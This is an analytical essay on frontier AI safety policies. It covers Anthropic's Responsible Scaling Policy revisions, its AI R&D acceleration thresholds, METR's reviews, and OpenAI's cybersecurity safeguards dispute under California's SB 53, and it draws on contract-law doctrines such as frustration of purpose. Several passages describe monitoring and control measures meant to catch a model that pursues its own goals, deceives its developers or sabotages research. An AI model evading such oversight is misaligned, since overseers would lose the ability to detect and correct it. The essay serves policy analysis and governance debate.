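Up to Opus 4.6, the problem was the proxy, which consisted of short tasks with automatic scoring. The threshold, "fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher", meant the same in February 2026 as it had in 2024, and people could still argue sensibly about whether a model met it. But those tasks no longer helped answer that question. A junior researcher also has to manage a vague project for weeks and decide what is worth doing, and a model can beat every cut-off for speeding up code without being able to do either.

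Anthropic designed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint to give early warning, and passing it was supposed to trigger tests for the full threshold. The checkpoint had not failed, but nobody had built tests for the full threshold that could give a clear answer.

In English courts, if the evidence leaves a question in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses. In *Rhesa Shipping v. Edmunds* (1985), a ship had sunk in calm water and nobody knew why. To claim on their insurance, the owners had to prove that the policy covered the cause, and they suggested that a submarine had hit the ship. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine very unlikely but wear and tear even less likely, so he ruled for the owners. The House of Lords reversed his decision because a judge doesn't have to choose the less improbable of two explanations and can find that the owners haven't proved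 their case.

Under version 2.2, the burden of proof was on Anthropic, which had promised "empirical tests that provide strong evidence" that a model lacked the relevant skills. A survey of 16 employees is evidence, but I don't think it is strong evidence or an empirical test of the model. The better reading is that Anthropic had not met its standard for Opus 4.6 and should have acted as though the model had crossed AI R&D-4. That would have been no disgrace, since Anthropic had anticipated in a footnote to version 2.2 "a substantial period" in which a model isn't demonstrably close to a threshold but the company can't rule it out.

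Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded in its log on 10 February 2026 that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still did most of what crossing the threshold would have required. ASL-3 security was already in place. The threshold also called for a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model that pursues its own goals, and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on that subject, as it had committed to do when it launched Opus 4.5.

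The main thing missing was a follow-up assessment showing that the model was well below AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would have had to provide one if it had treated the model as over AI R&D-4. Whether a model was well below AI R&D-5 became the main question nine months later.

Two weeks after the log entry, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Version 3.4 no longer refers to an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. If it can't tell, the threshold stays unmet, so Anthropic has to do less than before when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models are safe at that point, which would put the burden of proof back on the developer, but it says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations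 alone. It now has to publish risk reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and these cover the danger from models with goals of their own, so the public may get more information than before.

### What it means to double the pace of progress

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the research threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the pace. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

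In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of 3. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one, or 9² = 81 times. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must supply 81/3 = 27 = 3³, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall well short of that.

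Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February. In version 3.0 it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' output, and in April version 3.1 clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In July version 3.4 settled what the pace has to exceed. If *R* is the current rate of progress, *C* the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *F* the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, then the pace has doubled when

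R ≥ 2 × max(C, F)

The comparison with *F* can decide the result. Suppose *F* is 1, and growth in computing power slows so much that progress would fall to 0.5 without AI but runs at 1.2 with it. AI has then made progress 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because it requires a rate of 2. Anthropic explained that in such a case progress might continue at the same speed, whereas it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That purpose is coherent, but the clarification excludes cases that a reader of the earlier text might have counted. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the August risk report covers. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so by then the definition was a problem as well as the tests.

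Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling for version 3.4's threshold to apply. Version 2.0 similarly covered progress that Anthropic "observed or projected". If the threshold counted only observed progress, it would be triggered late. For example, if the pace starts at 1 and rises steadily by 1 each year, it reaches 2 after 12 months, but its average over the previous year doesn't reach 2 until month 18, when the actual pace is 2.5.

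### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

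The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2. If the figure of 1.97 had a standard error of just 0.2, the chance that the true value was 2 or more would be about 44%. Anthropic expected that it had overestimated, which lowers that chance, but it would still be far too large to rule out. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that is hard to dispute.

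METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. These views would have been enough to trigger safeguards under version 2.2, because they did not rule out a crossing, but they required no action under version 3.4.

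METR published a wider study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR described much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted material.

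### The threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in successive filings to the US securities regulator as the company prepared to go public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

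A day before that last filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in its system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

The wording and purpose of version 3.4 both support Anthropic's decision. The wording covers expected progress, and a company that waits to observe a doubling will learn of it months late. The decision also went against Anthropic's short-term interest, and because the evidence was still disputed, a company that wanted to avoid its own policy could easily have waited for more data. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among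 the material it could not discuss. Anthropic disclosed its most important decision under the policy so far in a share prospectus. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the company had logged much smaller changes.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of how its models behave. Its risk reports on this work are to go to at least one disinterested outside reviewer. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic requires such a review whenever a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D".

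That definition doesn't settle whether Anthropic owes a review, because Anthropic has met the threshold without concluding that any particular model crosses it. I think it would be wrong for Anthropic to argue that it therefore has no highly capable model and owes no review. Acceleration is measured across several generations of models, so no single model can double the pace by itself. On that reading, acceleration could never trigger a review, and section 203 of the Restatement weighs against such a result. Anthropic also wrote that the threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models". Anthropic could more reasonably argue that the duty begins only with the future models on which it based its decision. The question will need an answer soon, since the next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

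### A promise or an intention

Critics doubted from early on that the policy bound Anthropic to much. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* applied what it called the LeCun test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be good enough even at a company run by a sceptic. In the critic's view, version 2.0 failed because it left nearly every hard question to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. On this view, a company that sets its own tests, replaces them and marks the results has only said what it intends to do.

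American contract law makes a similar distinction. According to a comment on section 2 of the Restatement, words that leave performance entirely up to the speaker are not a promise. But a speaker who keeps a power to amend the terms may still have made one. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), an employer had kept the right to change or end its arbitration scheme. The Supreme Court of Texas still held that the employer had made a real promise, because it had to give ten days' notice to end the scheme and could not apply a change to disputes it already knew about.

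Anthropic has a mixed record of giving notice of changes. It replaced the tasks in version 1.0 before explaining the change. In version 2.0 it promised to publish amendments "before any changes take effect", but version 3.4 allows it to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date, which may mean no notice. But it has dated and logged every version and given reasons for most changes, which is much more than xAI did when it modified MASK.

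Anthropic replies that it always called the policy a living document, that amendments have needed the board's approval since version 1.0, and that its early tests were poor. All of that is true. A company still bound to five tasks from 2023 would learn nothing from them about a model released in 2026. After some discussion, the critic agreed that fixing specific safeguards in advance would be wasteful and that general commitments were better, although strong ones would need outside auditors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written in response to version 3.0, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that readers easily got the impression that the company was binding itself to commitments it could not later change.

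I think the critics have had the stronger case only since February 2026. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 let Anthropic replace any test it liked, but it had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out, so it gained nothing from a bad test. That was a real promise even though it named no benchmark. Without that rule, Anthropic decides both how to measure the threshold and whether the result is clear enough to act on. It could restore much of that promise by treating the threshold as crossed unless an outside reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence agrees that Anthropic has ruled it out.

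## Frustration of purpose, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

When Anthropic removed the burden of proof from its policy in February 2026, it also removed its promise to pause, which was a promise to stop developing and releasing models that it couldn't make safe enough. It explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. In contract law, frustration of purpose ends a contract when an unforeseen event destroys the purpose both sides shared. A company whose benchmark has changed could make a similar argument, though courts rarely accept it.

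### A coronation and a naval review

In June 1902 C. S. Henry saw a notice at a flat on Pall Mall, in London, offering windows for watching Edward VII's coronation processions. He agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms during the day on 26 and 27 June, and paid £25 in advance. Then the King fell ill, no procession passed on either day, and Henry refused to pay the other £50. The Court of Appeal ruled for him in *Krell v. Henry* (1903), which established the doctrine of frustration of purpose.

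Henry could still have sat in the rooms, and the letters that made up the contract didn't mention a coronation. But Lord Justice Vaughan Williams found that both sides had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract. He also thought neither side could reasonably have had the cancellation in mind.

He contrasted this with a cab hired at a high price to go to Epsom on Derby day. The passenger would still have to pay if the race didn't take place, because seeing it was the passenger's own reason for the journey and any other cab would have done as well. Lord Justice Romer agreed that Henry should win, but only "with some doubt", because Henry might have accepted the risk that no procession would pass.

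The same court reached the opposite result in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903). Hutton had hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to see the King review the navy and to cruise round the fleet. The review was cancelled when the King fell ill, but the ships were still at anchor and Hutton could still have run the cruise. He had to pay, because one of his two purposes was still possible and the commercial risk was his.

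### Foreseeable risks and surviving value

The Supreme Court of California explained the limits of the doctrine in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). William Murphy, a car dealer, leased a site in Beverly Hills in August 1941 for selling new cars. On 1 January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the war, the federal government stopped new-car sales, though it soon allowed them to buyers with priority. The owners told Murphy that he could use the site for other business or sublet it, and offered to reduce the rent if he couldn't make a profit. He left in March anyway, and they sued him.

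Justice Traynor ruled for the owners. Congress had given the president power over industrial production more than a year before the lease, and people were rushing to buy cars because they expected a shortage. An experienced dealer should have seen the danger, and since the lease didn't address it, Traynor inferred that Murphy had accepted the risk. The owners also found other tenants quickly, which showed that the site still had value.

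Traynor compared two Prohibition-era leases. One allowed only a saloon, and a court excused the tenant when selling alcohol became illegal. The other allowed a saloon and a cigar store, and that tenant had to keep paying rent because he could still sell cigars.

The leading modern English case arose from Brexit. The European Medicines Agency had leased offices in London until 2039, with no right to end the lease early. After Britain voted to leave, the EU moved the agency to Amsterdam, and the agency told its landlord that Brexit would end the lease. At the 2017 rate, rent and service charges for the remaining 20 years would have come to about €360 million.

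In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), the High Court ruled against the agency. Mr Justice Marcus Smith accepted that nobody could have been expected to plan for Brexit in 2011, when the parties made their agreement. But he found that something might well force the agency to leave during the 25-year lease, and that the lease provided for this. The agency could transfer the lease or sublet the offices on strict terms, and otherwise had to keep paying rent, whatever its reason for leaving. He also found that the parties shared no purpose beyond the lease itself, since the landlord wanted secure rent and the agency wanted flexibility.

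To tell a failed purpose from a bad bargain, Marcus Smith suggested asking whether a different price would leave neither side with a complaint. If it would, no shared purpose has failed. A lower fare would have satisfied the passenger to Epsom, but Henry would still have had no procession to watch, however little he paid.

### The elements, and events a party brings about

Section 265 of the Restatement sets out the American rule. A party's remaining duties end if:

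- something happens that the contract was made on the basic assumption would not happen;
- it substantially frustrates that party's principal purpose;
- that party was not at fault; and
- neither the contract's language nor the circumstances show that the duties should continue.

Another American case, *Dorn v. Goetz*, quotes an older version of the rule, which also protects only a promisor "who is without fault in causing the frustration".

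A party can fail the fault requirement without behaving badly. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company operated five trawlers, including one it had hired, the *St Cuthbert*. Each needed a licence to fish with a particular kind of net, and the government offered the company only three licences. The company chose three other boats, then argued that the *St Cuthbert*'s lack of a licence had ended the hire. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Canada, ruled against the company because it could have licensed the *St Cuthbert*. The company doubtless had good business reasons, as the High Court of Justice observed, but it couldn't use its own choice as an excuse for ending the hire.

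### Does a changed benchmark excuse the company?

A company invoking this doctrine would argue that when it made its promise, it and its readers assumed the named test would stay the same. It would say that the maintainers then changed the test in a way nobody could have foreseen, so the score no longer means what it did and the promise has lost its purpose. Since the company didn't cause the change or agree to bear the risk of it, it would conclude that it no longer has to keep the promise.

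Few companies could truthfully say that they had assumed a stable test. Magic knew that LiveCodeBench would grow, xAI reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks, and Anthropic described its first tasks as placeholders. Magic could plausibly claim a narrower assumption, that LiveCodeBench's maintainers would keep publishing new problems. Its method of choosing problems works only while they do, and Magic and its readers probably took this for granted.

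The claim that nobody could have foreseen the change is weaker still. OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified 18 months after introducing it, and its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted only months. Anyone who ties a long-lasting promise to an AI benchmark can foresee that the benchmark will change, even if they can't foresee the particular fault, such as METR's mistake in fitting its curves. The European Medicines Agency lost its case for a similar reason. It couldn't have foreseen Brexit, but it could have foreseen having to move.

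A foreseeable event can still excuse someone from a promise. Henry didn't have to pay, even though a king of 60 might easily fall ill. The High Court of Justice treated foreseeability as one factor among several, and it should count for more when the person making the promise had time and expert help to plan for the risk. Henry hired his rooms by letter six days before he needed them, whereas a company may spend months on a safety framework and can add a fallback clause in one paragraph.

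The argument fails most clearly on the question of purpose. A company that promises to act when a model scores 50% on a test is using the test to detect a dangerous ability. If the test leaks or saturates, the danger is still there. It may even have grown, since tests usually saturate because models have become more capable. The company has lost a way to measure the danger, whereas Henry lost the procession that was the purpose of his contract.

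Marcus Smith's point about price also applies to the threshold. If moving the threshold from 50% to 62% on edition 2 of Test T restores the original level of protection, the number needed adjusting but the purpose is intact. Even Magic's better claim fails for this reason, since Magic can still compare models on old problems or on its private benchmarks when it has no fresh problems.

A commitment can lose its purpose even if its test still works. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that scores above 50% on questions about making a particular virus, and a cheap vaccine then makes the virus harmless. The score would still measure the same thing, but holding back the model would no longer protect anyone, a situation close to Henry's case.

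A company isn't responsible for the change when independent maintainers re-grade a test. But xAI made its own modifications to MASK, and OpenAI withdrew a test it had helped to build. A company that trains on a test's public tasks, or saturates the test by building a stronger model, has also helped cause the problem it complains of.

Frustration is also an awkward defence for the maker of a safety promise. The party who pleads it is normally the one who was going to receive something that has become useless, as Henry was. A safety commitment is meant to protect the public, so members of the public would be the natural people to say it had become useless.

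A successful plea of frustration would end the whole contract automatically, without any attempt to repair it. In the LIBOR case, the judges instead supplied a reasonable new rate and kept the shares in force. A company that sincerely wants to keep its promise after a test changes should prefer the LIBOR solution.

### Anthropic's promise before and after

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, which compares the old and new versions, reads this as implying a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

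The old promise at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

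Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two lists. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including much stronger security. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

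Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

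Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Anthropic left this gap deliberately, arguing that if careful companies pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But outsiders would most want a promise to hold during a close race with a careless competitor.

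The new version also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know how safe its competitors are. Under version 2.0, Anthropic kept to the higher standard unless it found that another developer fell short, whereas under version 3.0 it keeps to the lower standard unless it has a clear lead or strong evidence that the others are safe. Companies can rarely inspect each other's safety work, so this change may matter more than either exception.

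### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its models had approached some thresholds, but the science of testing couldn't settle whether they had passed them. In biology, models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before laboratory trials finished. This uncertainty weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.

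The other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the security needed to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

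Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, led the rewrite at Anthropic. He says the original goals of such policies were to get companies to build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting a company to pause unilaterally, he says, was never a central goal.

Karnofsky also thought the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The danger he describes is real, but Anthropic could have kept the promise and reduced the danger by letting an outside reviewer judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

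### How outsiders judged the change

GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after a closer look. It thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. It also valued the published "roadmap" of safety goals and the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

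A promise can influence a company even if the company would probably break it when the time came. GovAI itself notes that the old wording made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. It doesn't expect the same reaction to a risk report that finds an unacceptable danger and then justifies the release.

Other critics felt misled because Anthropic had let its promise look firmer than it was, and some argued that the promise had been firmer than Anthropic now suggested. GovAI agreed that the company had failed to correct the impression. It worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. It also said that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

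### Would Anthropic have been excused?

Anthropic used its power to amend the policy and didn't claim that events had released it from its promise. But its reasons resemble frustration of purpose closely enough to be worth testing against the doctrine's elements.

Anthropic would have to show that both it and its readers had assumed other companies and governments would follow. Anthropic says it "hoped" they would, which is weaker than assuming it as the basis for the whole promise. Readers had even less reason to assume it, because Anthropic had presented its commitments as its own. As with the agency and its landlord, the two sides wanted different things. Anthropic hoped to influence the industry, while many readers mainly wanted protection from Anthropic's own models.

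The problem was also foreseen. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it wrote an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. Marcus Smith held that the agency could leave its lease only in the ways the lease allowed, and a judge would probably have told Anthropic to use the exception in its policy. To do so, Anthropic would have had to find that a particular competitor fell short, and then make the case for regulation.

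In any case, the competitive problem was still a prediction. Anthropic feared pausing while less careful companies went ahead, but it wrote in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen". By contrast, Murphy's lease and Henry's rooms had already lost at least some of their value when Murphy and Henry refused to pay.

Much of the promise's purpose had also survived. By Anthropic's account, the policy had pushed it to build better defences against misuse, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers had drawn on the idea. The effort to build agreement about the risks had mostly failed. If these were the promise's purposes, Anthropic was in a similar position to Hutton, who could still use his steamboat to cruise round the fleet after the naval review was cancelled.

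A defender of Anthropic could define the promise's purpose more broadly, as reducing the danger from all AI. If a pause by Anthropic would let a more reckless company take the lead, keeping the promise would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. That would be worse than Henry's position, since he would only have wasted his money. The argument is serious, but it relies on a forecast of how competitors would behave, made by a company that would gain from not pausing. The old exception at least required evidence about an actual competitor.

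Anthropic's case for frustration of purpose is strongest on the requirement that it not be at fault. It didn't cause governments to move slowly, and it had no control over its competitors. But it wrote the ambiguous thresholds and chose how fast to build the models that were approaching them.

Anthropic's case therefore lacks the shared assumption, the unforeseen event and the loss of purpose that frustration requires. Karnofsky's explanation supports this conclusion. He said the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws and was not prompted by a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. Design flaws are a good reason to amend a promise, but realizing in hindsight that one promised too much does not count as frustration.

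### Excuse, amendment and breach

The law distinguishes three cases in which a promise is withdrawn, and people who relied on the promise can expect something different in each. People who argue publicly about version 3.0 often treat every withdrawal as a broken promise.

| | When it applies | What happens to the promise | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | An unforeseen event destroys the purpose through no fault of the company | It ends when the event happens | Proof of the event, and a fair settlement of anything already paid |
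| Amendment | The company reserved a power to change the promise and follows its own procedure | The old text applies until the new one takes effect | Clear notice, and performance of whatever was already due |
| Breach | The promise applied and the company didn't keep it | It still applies | What performance would have given, or compensation |

An excused party no longer has to perform, but courts can still divide the losses. Henry gave up his claim to the £25 he had paid, so Krell kept it. Under a 1943 statute, an English court could now order its return, minus an allowance for Krell's expenses. Section 272 of the Restatement lets an American court protect people who spent money in reliance on the contract. The public pays nothing for a safety promise, so an excused company would mainly owe outsiders the evidence they need to check its excuse.

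Anthropic's change was an amendment. People who had relied on the old promise, such as an employee who joined because of it or a company that copied it, could have read that the policy might change. So they couldn't insist that Anthropic keep the promise forever, but they could expect clear and timely notice of the change.

Anthropic explained its reasons fully but gave little warning. It published version 3.0 of the policy on the day it took effect, despite having promised to publish changes beforehand. Its announcement never used the word "pause". In the policy, Anthropic explained more directly that it had committed to making its models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did, and that it no longer made that commitment. Its changelog describes earlier amendments one by one, but calls this one "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement.

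The timing of an amendment also matters. If a company waits until a model has crossed a threshold and then deletes the threshold, it has followed its procedure but escaped a duty that had already arisen. Under the employer's scheme in *Halliburton*, amendments did not apply to disputes the employer already knew about. A safety promise needs the same limit, or the company can always escape its duties by amending the promise.

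Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until Anthropic needed its exception. He decided against it, partly because he rightly thought a last-minute exit would teach other companies that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. The best evidence that Anthropic was amending its promise rather than evading it is that it made the change before it had found that any model required a pause.

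The old promise would probably have mattered within nine months. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which GovAI traces to the highest research threshold in the old policy. Crossing that older threshold would have called for security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to achieve that security within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. Anthropic would therefore have had to choose between a long pause and publicly invoking its exception. The new policy instead required more monitoring, security research and outside review.

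An amendment doesn't excuse a failure to meet the old text. Anthropic still owed the missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 to people who had relied on version 2.2, and it could have published the assessment after version 3.0 took effect.

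## When the law requires a company to follow its own framework

Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, so when the company dropped it, people who had relied on it could do little except complain. California had already created a stronger kind of commitment. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The state can sue a company that doesn't, so a court may have to decide what a framework means. The first public dispute of this kind began in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous.

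### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its rules on frameworks apply only to those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025). *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

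The company chooses the thresholds. It may promise to act when a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon, or when a model scores above 50% on Test T, and the state can enforce either promise.

The company can also change its framework, which it must review every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law doesn't define that term. Nobody has to approve the change, and the company doesn't have to announce it beforehand. A company could therefore weaken a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. A court might refuse to let it rely on an amendment that nobody outside could have read, but SB 53 doesn't clearly rule this out.

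A company that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and says it complied may still be liable for the violation, even if the statement is excused.

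Suppose the Test T pledge is in a framework of this kind. The company's model scores 46% on edition 1 and 58% on edition 2, and the company doesn't pause. It has complied under the fixed-edition reading but broken the law under the current-edition reading. The duty to publish and justify changes doesn't help outsiders here, because the test's maintainers changed the test and the company didn't change its framework. If the pledge had named edition 1, the company would have to modify its framework to move to edition 2, and explain the change publicly.

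New York's RAISE Act now takes the same approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
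|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

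A court could have applied New York's original ban regardless of what a company had written about itself, but under the current versions of both laws, most of the argument will be about what the company wrote.

### The safeguard OpenAI left out

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached the High level but couldn't rule it out, so the company applied the rating as a precaution.

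The OpenAI framework lists four responses to a High rating in cybersecurity. One covers large-scale internal deployment, meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, and requires safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard in Appendix C.2. These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI went ahead without these safeguards.

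In the system card, OpenAI nearly conceded the facts. It was monitoring how its staff used the model, but only after they had used it. It wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it has to show that its safeguards work. So the dispute was mostly about whether the requirement applied.

OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

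### Two readings of the cybersecurity clause

The framework sets out each threshold in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the risk column.

OpenAI's reading is still stronger than Calvin acknowledged. The risk column for High cybersecurity has two paragraphs. One describes criminals using the model to carry out more attacks, which matches the safeguards against misuse. The other, which begins with "in conjunction with", describes a model that could get past OpenAI's own controls, which matches the safeguards against misalignment. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to identify how a risk could arise and then choose safeguards that address it. If the risk arises only when a model has both abilities, a model with only one arguably needs no safeguard against it.

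Appendix C.2 is the main obstacle to that reading. It lists several claims OpenAI could prove to meet the High standard against misalignment, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is that "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations show the model cannot act autonomously". So the framework already treats the argument OpenAI made in February as something to prove in a Safeguards Report once the requirement applies. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement would apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and OpenAI could never prove the claim for those models. The claim would then have no use in the only category where a High rating triggers these safeguards, and section 203 of the Restatement weighs against such a reading.

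Another table has the same effect. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for any model found to have long-range autonomy that is also High in any tracked category, including biology. If the cybersecurity clause applied only to models with both long-range autonomy and High cybersecurity capability, it would add little beyond making that response mandatory.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, interpreted the clause as the Midas Project does, long before anyone had a stake in the answer. It summarised the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment once cyber capabilities were High, though it added "probably". This is useful evidence of how a reasonable reader would understand the clause. OpenAI's account of what it had privately meant, published on the day of the release, is much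 weaker evidence.

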